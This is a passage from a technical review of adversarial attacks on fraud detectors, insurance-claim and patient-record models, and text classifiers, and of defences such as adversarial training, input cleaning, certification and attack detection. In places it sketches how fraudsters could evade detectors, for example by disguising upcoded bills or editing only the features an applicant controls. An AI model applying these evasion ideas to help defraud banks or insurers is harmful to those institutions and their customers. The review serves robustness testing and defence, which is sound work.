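- They ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards.
- They repaired the record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- They repaired it and also froze every feature that the applicant couldn't change, such as entries from a credit bureau.

The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs. The online payments come from a collection called IEEE-CIS.

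| Treatment of the rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repair at every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Repair and freeze | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A tester who ran the attack and then discarded invalid loan records would find about four successes and might call the model safe. With the validity rules built in, the same attack found more than 2,800, roughly a tenth of the test records. The low count after filtering showed only that the first attack rarely produced valid records. A real applicant need not have that difficulty, because an application form enforces many of the rules automatically.

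Freezing features increased the number of valid successes on loans, although it gave the attacker less freedom. In the paper's results without freezing, 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in all. Freezing left that total almost the same but made every record valid, presumably because the attack could no longer break rules that involved the frozen features.

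On online payments, freezing had the opposite effect and removed most of the successful attacks. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the model relying on features the attacker can't control. A bank can't tell from the first two rows of the table which of these situations it is in, so a test needs both the rules and a realistic list of what the attacker can change.

#### Which model looks safest

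When fraud is rare, a model can reach high accuracy by labelling every record genuine. FraudBench therefore uses PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model finds fraudulent records without flagging too many genuine ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of positive records, which is 0.20 for the loans.

The researchers compared model families using an attack that needs no gradients. When the attack ignored the rules on online payments, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC (0.109) and the boosting model XGBoost had the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network the lowest (0.432).

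Neither ranking is enough to choose a model, because the first includes impossible records and the second may mostly reflect performance on ordinary data. In the gradient tests on online payments, none of the altered records was valid, yet the filtered score was 0.433, exactly the neural network's score without an attack, apparently because unaltered records replaced the rejected ones. The researchers did not run the gradient-free attack with the rules built in, so the benchmark does not show which model family does best against an attacker who follows the rules.

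#### How the defences did

The next table shows PR-AUC when the gradient attack repaired records and left the frozen features unchanged. Clipping moves values more than three standard deviations from the average back within that range before they reach the model. The ensemble averages the predictions of a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

| Data | No attack | Attacked, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
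|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training did best on all three data sets and removed the attack's entire effect on the loan data. Clipping did not help on the loan data and made results worse on the other two. This isn't surprising, since the attack could change a value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely needed extreme values.

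However, the defended network had trained on the same kind of attack that it then faced. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training also protects against other attacks, using Lending Club data and again changing only features that applicants control. Training against one gradient attack helped against other gradient attacks, but much less against random corruption of the values. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most even protection without lowering performance on unchanged data.

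### Setting the limit in money

A tenth of a standard deviation is an odd limit to set on a fraudster's changes, because a change of that size may be trivial for one feature and expensive for another. Zeng and colleagues recommend that future tests use the attacker's actual costs.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, had already built a test this way. They assign a price to each change and subtract the total from what the attacker would gain:

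profit = gain − cost of the changes.

If a fraudulent payment is worth $200 and getting it accepted requires changes that cost $30, the profit is $170. The same changes would lose money on a payment of $20. An attacker might also prefer to raise the payment to $2,000 because the profit is much larger, even though this can move the transaction far from the original.

In tests by Kireev and colleagues on online payments, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over three models, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10, 57% with $30 and 68% with no limit. A bank can learn more from these three rates than from one, because they show how much protection it would gain by making attacks more expensive. The prices are estimates, but the researchers point out that the defender needs only a lower bound, since a model that withstands an attacker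 at those prices should also withstand one who has to pay more.

Almost every attack on TabNet, a neural network for data in tables, succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time on ordinary payments.

Kireev and colleagues also trained models without any of the features that the attacker could change, which makes this kind of attack impossible. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the online payments and from 68.0% to 55.6% on a set of home-loan applications, where guessing gives about 50%. On a third task, detecting automated Twitter accounts, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%. The comparison is easy to run, and on the Twitter data it showed so little gain from keeping those features that the researchers didn't test their more elaborate defences there.

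## Testing detectors of medical insurance fraud

A doctor who bills an insurer can manipulate the record more freely than a bank client can, because the doctor writes it. Before sending the bill, the doctor can replace one treatment code with another, leave one out or add one. The altered bill must still be plausible to the insurer, but the published attacks on insurance data don't check whether it is.

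### What the data contain

The insurance records that Fursov and colleagues attacked in 2020 come from an earlier study, *Sequence embeddings help to identify fraudulent cases in healthcare insurance* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2019), which used data from a large international health insurer to build a fraud detector. The paper that introduced CASCADA describes the data as the histories of 381,013 patients, but the 2019 paper describes 381,013 doctor's bills containing 3.3 million items. Each item has one of 2,205 treatment codes and details such as its cost. The codes are anonymous, so an outsider can't look up what a treatment was.

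A bill is labeled "fraudulent" if its final amount was corrected, which can happen for different reasons. The label may therefore include honest billing mistakes, and any fraud that the clerk missed is labeled honest. About 2% of the bills in the 2019 paper are labeled fraudulent, and 1.5% of the records in the two 2020 papers.

No single treatment is a strong sign of fraud, as the highest correlation between any treatment and the fraud label was only 0.024. The best detector turns each treatment into an embedding of 300 numbers and keeps the largest value in each position across the whole bill. It then combines these values with details such as the patient's age and the doctor's speciality. Its ROC AUC was 0.906, but its PR-AUC was only 0.245. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.02, so the detector is far better than chance, but it would still raise many false alarms or miss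 many frauds.

Fursov and colleagues also attacked fraudulent bills by trying each of 100 random treatments and adding the one that changed the model's output the most. This did much more damage than adding one treatment at random, and it harmed the embedding-based detector more than a boosting model. The embedding-based detector may be more vulnerable because it keeps only the largest values, so a single extra treatment can replace many of them at once. Attacking only the frauds was sensible, but a real insurer is unlikely to score 100 versions of the same bill for a fraudster.

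### Why overall accuracy misleads

Consider 10,000 patients, 150 of whom have fraudulent records. A model that labels everyone honest is 98.5% accurate and catches nobody.

Suppose a detector catches 90 of the 150 frauds and wrongly flags 50 of the 9,850 honest patients. Its recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 60%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 90/140, or 64%. Its accuracy is 98.9%, barely higher than the useless model's.

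The table shows how two hypothetical attacks would affect this detector. One would make it miss 72 of the 90 frauds it had detected, and the other would make it flag as fraud half of the legitimate records it had classified correctly.

| | No attack | Frauds escape | Honest patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| Honest patients flagged | 50 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 98.2% | 49.9% |
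| Detected frauds that escape | – | 80% | 0% |

The attack that makes the detector miss frauds lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the detector then catches only 12% of frauds. The usual attack success rate is also a poor measure of the harm. It would be 0.7% for this attack and 49.5% for the other attack, because 99% of the correctly classified records are honest.

A tester should therefore report the number of frauds detected before the attack and the share of those that escape after it, which is 72/90 or 80% here. The tester should report false alarms separately, because a different attacker might want to cause them. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe claims approval as a conflict of interests in which doctors and hospitals want the highest payment and insurers the lowest.

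### What the attacks did

The CASCADA paper attacked a logistic regression, as in its other tests, not the detector from 2019. "Changed" is the normalised edit distance.

| Attack | Accuracy drop | Changed | Log perplexity | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 47 points | 73% | 4.90 | 0.26 |
| Markov chain | 29 points | 70% | 4.50 | 0.19 |
| CASCADA | 26 points | 49% | 4.28 | 0.11 |
| HotFlip | 92 points | 46% | 6.75 | 0.37 |

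On these data, HotFlip did far more damage than CASCADA with slightly fewer edits, although Fursov and colleagues conclude that their attacks outperform the baselines. CASCADA's only clear advantage is that its records score as more plausible under a language model.

The accuracy drops don't measure how many frauds would get through. If the test records had the usual share of fraud, a drop of 92 points means 9,200 extra errors per 10,000 patients. At most 150 of those can be missed frauds, so in at least 9,050 the model flags an honest patient. For CASCADA, the same calculation gives at least 2,450 flagged honest patients out of 2,600 extra errors.

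ROC AUC is more informative here because it gives both classes equal weight. HotFlip lowered it by 0.78 and CASCADA by 0.13. But the attacks altered honest records as well as fraudulent ones, so these drops reflect both missed fraud and false alarms.

In the DILMA paper, the target model was 99% accurate on these data and the substitute 98%, so the substitute may have been no more accurate than a model that always predicts "honest". The table gives NAD, as defined in the DILMA paper, before and after adversarial training. The last column shows how well a second network distinguished altered records from ordinary ones.

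| Attack | NAD before | NAD after | ROC AUC of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| SamplingFool | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| DILMA | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| DILMA with sampling | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

Retraining did not weaken DILMA with sampling, but the attack had little effect even before retraining. Fursov and colleagues also present DILMA as hard to detect, but on these data the second network recognised its records almost perfectly. SamplingFool was hard to recognise but changed hardly any predictions. It draws records that resemble ordinary ones, nearly all of which are honest, and this may explain both results.

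After retraining, HotFlip had a low NAD but still lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.23, compared with 0.61 before.

NAD also averages over all patients, which makes the small values in the table almost impossible to interpret. If every fraudulent record escaped detection after a single edit and every honest record kept its label, this perfect attack would have a NAD of only 0.015, because 1.5% of records are fraudulent. SamplingFool's 0.01 could therefore mean that most of the frauds escaped or that none did. The test set of 34,970 records should include about 525 frauds, enough to calculate an escape rate, but the published averages combine both classes.

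### Which edits a doctor could make

Insurance records in the DILMA paper have 5.75 codes on average. Changing 46% of a record that long, as HotFlip did in the CASCADA paper, means replacing two or three codes. On a real bill, each new code would need a matching price. The doctor would also have to be one who provides that treatment, because a knee operation billed by an eye doctor will attract attention whatever the model predicts.

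A more realistic change is upcoding, or billing for something more expensive than the service provided. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) gives an example from the US agency that runs Medicare, in which a doctor bills a follow-up visit as a comprehensive visit by a new patient. Upcoding an honest bill makes it fraudulent, so the correct answer changes. An adversarial example would therefore have to start with a fraudulent bill and disguise it, for instance by using whichever inflated code the detector accepts. The disguise must also preserve the fraudster's gain, since replacing the false items with genuine ones would remove the fraud instead of hiding it.

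Even an expert may sometimes struggle to decide on the correct answer. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, suggest that someone could select codes that are each truthful but together bring an unusually high payment. They did not test this idea, because their experiments were on medical images. Dowd points out that Medicare's rules raise the payment for some additional diagnoses. For example, a plan receives more for a patient with diabetes who also has heart failure, so recording both conditions may be accurate.

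In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), Finlayson says that the ways doctors and hospitals already game the billing system could count as "proto-adversarial attacks". *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* describes another type of fraud, kickbacks, in which a patient and a provider collude over services that the provider never delivered. If they agree on an ordinary treatment at an ordinary price, the codes may look normal without any manipulation.

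An insurer is in the best position to run a realistic test because it knows what the codes mean. It could start with frauds its model detects and edit them using only codes the same doctor might plausibly bill. After each edit, it would recalculate the price and reject any version that removes the fraudulent gain. It should also limit the number of queries, since each one would be a claim in a real attack.

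### Attacks on models of patient records

Researchers have done more work on attacking models that predict illness than on attacking fraud detectors. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Sun, Tang and colleagues attacked an LSTM to find which events and measurements in a patient's record were easiest to exploit. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) presents LAVA, a gradient-based attack designed to make few changes and avoid detection. It lowered the PR-AUC of models that use attention, a way of weighting the parts of a record, from 0.5 to 0.08.

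Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) came closer to the insurance setting in *MedAttacker* by using real insurance claims to attack models that predict heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. They had access only to the models' scores. Patients averaged about 40 visits, each with four or five diagnosis codes.

MedAttacker first measures how much each visit changes the prediction when added to the visits before it, and how much each code matters within its visit. These measurements set the starting probabilities for choosing a visit and then a code. The attack tries replacing the chosen code with up to ten others from the same medical category and keeps the replacement that changes the score most in the desired direction. It uses reinforcement learning to become more likely to choose positions where replacements worked well.

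The table shows the share of test records whose correct prediction became wrong after at most five replacements within 20 visits.

| Target model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet (uses the time between visits) | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| Retain (recurrent network) | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD (transformer) | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |

These rates are much lower than those of most attacks on text, perhaps because five codes are a small part of a long record and the replacements had to come from the same category. The rates also include records that the model already misclassified before the attack, which lowers them further. Allowing 15 replacements raised the rate for HiTANet on heart failure to 30.5%.

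Reinforcement learning added little to MedAttacker. With the same kind of replacements, PWWS, the thesaurus attack on text, averaged 10.5%, 14.3% and 14.9% on the three diseases, compared with 11.8%, 14.6% and 15.3% for MedAttacker. Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as a defence because SAnD, a transformer, did well on heart failure and dementia. But SAnD was easier to fool than Retain on kidney disease, so three models are too few to support that advice.

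In one example, three replacements lowered a patient's heart-failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. One changed lower back pain to a neck condition. Both belong to the same category of spinal problems, but an insurer might notice that a neck diagnosis doesn't match treatment for the lower back. *SurvAttack* (2024) extends this work to models that predict the time until an event such as death, and uses a medical ontology, a structured map of related concepts, to guide its edits.

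### A 99% success rate on the wrong kind of data

Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, reported an attack that succeeded 99% of the time against both an LSTM and XGBoost. Despite the title, their data seem to come from car insurance, since the features include "vehicle_claim" and "incident_severity". The data set has only 1,000 records.

The method creates records from random noise, although the abstract describes subtle changes to real claims. A generator receives a reward when a substitute model gives its output the desired label, so it learns to produce more such records. Nothing makes these records fraudulent, so a model that labels them honest is not necessarily wrong. The researchers also did not check whether the records could exist in practice. A fairer test would start with fraudulent claims and count how many escape detection after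 valid changes.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) examines whether AI agents can audit the security of clinical models, and cites getting a low risk score for a fraudulent claim as one motive for attacks. But no published study appears to have tested a claims detector that an insurer uses. The results on insurance data come from models that researchers trained themselves, without the price checks, provider checks and human reviewers that a fraudulent bill might also have to get past.

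## Defending a model and testing it again

Adding a defence changes the model, so earlier test results no longer apply. The defended model may also make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and an attacker who learns about the defence can change tactics. The steps below account for both problems.

1. Fix the threat model before choosing a defence. Write down what attackers can see, which edits they can make, how many queries they get and what makes a changed input valid.
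2. Add the defence.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Attack the whole defended system from the beginning, with an attack that takes the defence into account.

The tests of DILMA on retrained models seem to have omitted step 4, as did some tests of defences for bank transactions. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) warn that many defences work only against particular attacks and that an attack adapted to the defence can break them. For instance, if a spelling corrector processes the text before the classifier does, the attacker should search for typos that the corrector repairs wrongly.

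Steps 3 and 4 give two numbers, which a tester can combine:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

A model with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate gets 45% of all inputs right under attack. A defence that cuts the success rate to 40% but lowers clean accuracy to 75% leaves that figure at 45%, and the model makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

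### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model while it is learning. For each batch of training texts, the program creates altered versions that raise the current model's loss, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on both the original and altered texts. It then repeats this with the updated model on the next batch. Altered texts need the same validity checks in training as in testing, or the model learns from wrong labels.

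Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier this way with HotFlip. To save time, they computed the gradients once per text and flipped 20% of the characters at once. HotFlip's success rate in testing fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the model's error rate on unchanged news also fell, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes lowered the attack's success rate only to 95.63%, and adding noise to the character embeddings lowered it to 87.43%.

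The attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the items because it used HotFlip's full beam search, which is stronger than the shortcut used in training. Running the full search on every training text would take far longer, so adversarial training usually uses weaker attacks than those the model may later face.

Adversarial training also prepares the model for a particular kind of edit. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* compares BERT models trained on short movie reviews (SST-2) using either Charmer, limited to a single character edit, or TextGrad, which replaces words. The table shows how the models then fared against one-edit Charmer and TextFooler.

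| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one character edit | Success of word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| On character attacks | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| On word attacks | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Training on character edits did not protect against word replacement, and training on word replacement made the model slightly easier to fool with a typo. The word-trained model also lost 11 points of accuracy on clean reviews. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from about 4% to 23%, a small gain for so many new mistakes. The character-trained model did better, with accuracy under one-edit attacks rising from 33% to 69%. But Charmer fooled the ordinary model on every review when allowed up to ten edits, and the 20.34% figure doesn't show how the trained model would perform under that attack.

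#### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one attack carries over to others in newer models. They studied models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Most of their attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. Another inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score goes up.

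The table gives success rates against a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B. "Simple edits" are typos and duplicated, deleted or swapped words, and "suggested words" come from a masked language model. Higher numbers in the last column mean better ranking on ordinary searches.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Suggested words | Inserted sentence | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
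| On simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| On HotFlip swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| On inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that weakness but made the model slightly more vulnerable to edits. Combined training, which also added noise to the embeddings, gave the broadest protection without reducing ranking quality. Defensive training therefore does not always lower performance on clean data, as it did on SST-2.

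The success rates remained high partly because the attacker had up to 512 steps, with as many as 256 candidates at each. Under combined training, the attack with simple edits needed an average of 273 steps instead of 122, so the defence slowed attacks even where it did not stop them. Tamber and colleagues also found that smaller budgets made the models look more robust than they were. Testers should give the attack more queries until its success rate levels off, or at least report the budget.

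None of the training methods gave much protection against the attack that uses suggested words, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model in the study. This attack needs no access to the model's parameters.

### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to correct the text before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues built a spelling corrector for this in 2019. It is a recurrent network that predicts each intended word from the word's first letter, its last letter, the letters in between regardless of their order, and the surrounding words. The misspelling "beuatiful" is therefore encoded identically to "beautiful".

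Robust encodings, which Jones and colleagues introduced in 2020, group words that typos could turn into one another and give each group a single code, without trying to recover the original word. The classifier trains on these codes and never receives the spelling. If "form" and "from" share a code, swapping the middle letters of either doesn't change the classifier's input, but the classifier can no longer distinguish the two words.

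In the Charmer experiments, both defences lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2, from 92.43% to 88.53% with the corrector and to 83.94% with the encodings. Both defences assume the five limits on edits from the restricted Charmer test described earlier. The researchers first attacked the defences with all five limits in place, then dropped one limit at a time.

| Limits on the attacker | Success against the corrector | Success against the encodings |
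|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| May edit short words | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| May edit a word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| May change last characters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| May change first characters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| May use characters other than lowercase letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

With all five limits in place, attacks on the encodings succeed only 0.96% of the time. Dropping the rule about lowercase letters raises the success rate to 98.09%, probably because the attacker can then insert spaces. The encodings treat "beau tiful" as two words, neither of which belongs to the group for "beautiful". People can still read it, and the TextBugger attack already split words this way in 2018.

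The corrector may even have made the model easier to fool. Without limits, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the corrected model and 1.47 to fool BERT with no defence. A corrector that guesses the wrong word replaces a typo with a real word that may have a different meaning, and an attacker can search for such cases.

#### Unicode normalisation

Neither defence was built for the invisible and look-alike characters that Boucher and colleagues studied. Unicode normalisation handles some of these by converting different codes for the same character into one standard code. For example, it turns an accented letter stored as two codes into a single code, and the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text into ordinary ones.

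Standard normalisation does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters, so the program needs a separate table of look-alikes. It also has to remove invisible characters and reject or resolve the marks that reorder or delete text. Applying these steps to all text would damage some of it, since Russian needs its Cyrillic letters, Persian uses an invisible character within words, and Arabic mixed with English may need reordering marks. A safer rule is to look for characters that are out of place, such as one Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin word.

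After adding these steps, a tester should run the attacks on the raw text, before normalisation, and check that the classifier never receives an uncleaned copy. Normalisation does not protect against ordinary typos or replaced words.

### Proving that an edit cannot work

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. A certificate is a proof that no edit of a specified kind can change the model's prediction for a particular input. Interval bounds and random smoothing are two common ways to obtain one.

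#### Interval bounds

The interval-bound method starts with a list of permitted synonyms for each word. For each number in the word's embedding, it finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its synonyms. It then calculates, layer by layer, how low and how high the model's outputs could go if every number could take any value in its range. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of these synonyms can change the prediction. With eight synonyms for each of 20 words, a single calculation covers about 10^19 texts.

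Suppose a toy model gives each word two numbers, adds them up across a review, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Superb" has (2, 1), and its only synonym, "splendid", has (1, 2). Whichever word is used, each number is between 1 and 2, so the word contributes at least 1 + 1 = 2. If the rest of the review adds up to −1, the total is at least 1, which proves that swapping the words can't change the model's label to negative.

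If the rest adds up to −2.5, the lower bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. Yet the review is safe, because each word contributes 3, which makes the total 0.5. The bound is too low because it includes a word with the values (1, 1), which doesn't exist. In a deep network, this gap between the bound and the true total grows from layer to layer, so researchers usually have to train the model to keep its bounds tight.

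That training can lower a model's accuracy on unaltered text. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report in *S-GBT* that it lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on such text from 89.7% to 81.7% for IMDB film reviews and from 72.6% to 63.1% for Yahoo questions sorted by topic.

#### Random smoothing

Random smoothing works with any classifier because it uses only the classifier's answers. It makes many random versions of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the method to large language models and makes the versions by replacing random words with similar ones. Other smoothing methods delete words instead.

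Deletion allows a simple proof. Suppose each random version leaves out each word with a probability of 90%, and 95% of the versions of a review come out positive. An attacker replaces five words. The chance that a version leaves out all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, and such a version is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can affect at most 41% of the versions, so at least 95 − 41 = 54% are still positive, which is a majority and keeps the label positive.

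With six replacements, the attack can affect 47% of the versions, and the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the general rule for *r* replaced tokens:

new share ≥ old share − 1 + (deletion probability)^*r*.

The deletion rate has to be high for this to work. At 50%, the rule can't guarantee the label against even one replacement, because 0.95 − 1 + 0.5 is 0.45. But at 90%, the classifier has to label a 100-word review from about ten words. Smoothing is also slow. The method in that paper's comparison ran the model about 2,000 times per input.

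*AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions to certify against insertions and deletions as well as replacements, measured by edit distance. It applies to sequences in general, so a bank could in principle use it to certify a client's record against a few added purchases.

#### What a certificate promises

A certificate covers every attack within its limits, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover edits outside those limits. For example, a proof about synonym swaps doesn't cover typos. Bouri and colleagues also point out that many certified defences unrealistically assume the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use.

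A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. The deletion proof above covers any five replacements, including changing "great" to "terrible". If those replacements turn praise into criticism, the certificate guarantees that the model will give the wrong answer. With smoothing, the certificate itself also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates each label's share from a sample. Zhang and colleagues used 100,000 random versions of each text to reach 99.9% confidence.

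Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate. *Text-CRS* provides certificates for four kinds of word-level change, using different random noise for each. The table gives results for BERT on 500 texts from each data set.

| Texts and noise | Ordinary BERT, no attack | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
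| AG News, low | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| IMDB, low | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| IMDB, high | 91.5% | 78.8% | 91.8% | 84.0% | 89.2% |

These figures are close to ordinary accuracy, but they seem to count every certified text, however small the change its certificate covers. As the researchers required protection against larger changes, certified accuracy declined and then dropped abruptly to zero. Adding more noise protects against larger changes but lowers accuracy, as the last row shows. Reports of certified accuracy therefore need to state the size of the permitted change, as do reports of an attack's success rate.

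#### A certified figure that comes from attacks

S-GBT trains small convolutional and recurrent networks so that their outputs change slowly and smoothly when the embeddings change. Bouri and colleagues prove a bound on how far the outputs can move, and report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions. That figure is the share of predictions that survived a particle swarm attack on 1,000 questions the model had classified correctly beforehand, and it doesn't come from the proof.

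The convolutional network's clean accuracy on Yahoo was 63.3%, so its accuracy under attack, counted over all questions, is about 57%. The previous version of the method scored 67.3% in the paper's comparison. On Yahoo, every competing defence scores lower under attack than its clean accuracy, while S-GBT scores far higher than its clean accuracy, which suggests that the competitors' figures may count all questions. If so, S-GBT did worse than its predecessor here rather than 23.4 points better.

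### Detecting altered text

A detector flags suspected attacks for a person to check, rather than making the model resist them. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) relies on the observation that adversarial texts are unstable. Its detector uses the classifier's gradients to find the 20 most important words in a text, hides each in turn and measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves. A small recurrent network then uses the pattern of these movements to classify the text as altered or unaltered.

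Hiding a word moved the embedding about 1.9 times as far in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones. Across 18 combinations of data set, model and attack, the detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. It was below 85% in five of the six combinations with BERT-Attack, whose replacements fit their context well, although the abstract gives the accuracy as over 85%.

The detector worked on new data sets, but not always on new attacks. After training on DeepWordBug's typos, it had an F1 score of only 0.649 on texts from BERT-Attack. F1 combines precision and recall, and the best score is 1. A detector that flagged every text would score 0.667 if half of the test texts were altered, as in the training data.

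All the altered texts came from attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector would try to fool it too. Attacks such as TextFooler already produce many candidates, so the attacker could choose one that changes the prediction and whose embedding stays stable when words are hidden. Tuck and Verma report no such test, so their accuracy figures apply only to attackers who don't know that the detector exists. False alarms are a further problem where attacks are rare, as they are among bank transactions.

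### Defences for sequences of events

Detectors of fake reviewers, vandals and malware analyse a history of events, which an attacker can often add to but not erase. Two defences from 2025 are designed for this situation.

#### ROBAD and appended posts

*ROBAD* (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) identifies Wikipedia vandals and fraudulent Yelp reviewers from their posts. The attacker uses a text generator to write one more post that makes the account look harmless. ROBAD turns each post into an embedding, then combines these in order into one embedding for the user. It is trained on each user's history with and without an added post. A contrastive loss pulls the two versions of the same user's embedding together and pushes different users' embeddings apart, so that one extra post has less influence.

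The table shows F1 scores before the attack and after attacks with posts from two generators, PETGEN and LLaMA. TIES is part of a model that Facebook uses to find fake accounts.

| Model | Wikipedia: before | PETGEN | LLaMA | Yelp: before | PETGEN | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| ROBAD without attack training | 0.690 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.631 |
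| ROBAD | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.700 | 0.682 |

ROBAD's scores hardly changed under attack, and the second row shows that this was mostly due to training on added posts. But the scores were low to begin with. Half of the Wikipedia users in the data are vandals, so a program that labelled every user a vandal would have an F1 score of 0.667 under any attack, and ROBAD scores only slightly higher. He et al. also acknowledge that they tuned the defence only to new posts, so it may not help against someone who edits old ones.

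#### Filtering by behaviour units

*An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect malware from logs of the functions that Android apps call. Malware can't drop the calls it needs, so attackers hide them among harmless ones. The defence looks for behaviour units, which are short series of calls that serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file. It learns from unaltered logs which units best separate malware from ordinary software. It then deletes every call that isn't part of a complete unit, and a transformer classifies what remains.

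Suppose the units are D-C-H, B-G-A and D-F, and the log is D, E, B, G, E, C, H, A. The calls in D-C-H and B-G-A all appear in the right order, though not always next to each other. D-F is incomplete because the log has no F. The filter keeps D, B, G, C, H, A and removes both E's.

When inserted calls reached 40%, the method's F1 score fell from 0.983 to 0.923, while that of an ordinary LSTM fell from 0.987 to 0.753. Adversarial training scored 0.850 at the same level. Putting the filter in front of the LSTM raised its score from 0.753 to 0.870. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the filtering.

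The attack was not designed to get past the filter. It took calls from a generator that imitates harmless software and inserted them in random places. In the example, an attacker who knew the units could insert an F after the D to complete the unit D-F, which the filter would keep. A proper retest would insert whole units typical of harmless apps.

Ordinary changes in software reduced the model's performance more than this attack did. When Zhan and colleagues trained the model on apps from 2013 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its average F1 score was 0.719. The filter also relies on some events requiring others, as reading a file requires opening it first. Neighbouring purchases often have no such connection, so the method may not work for bank records.
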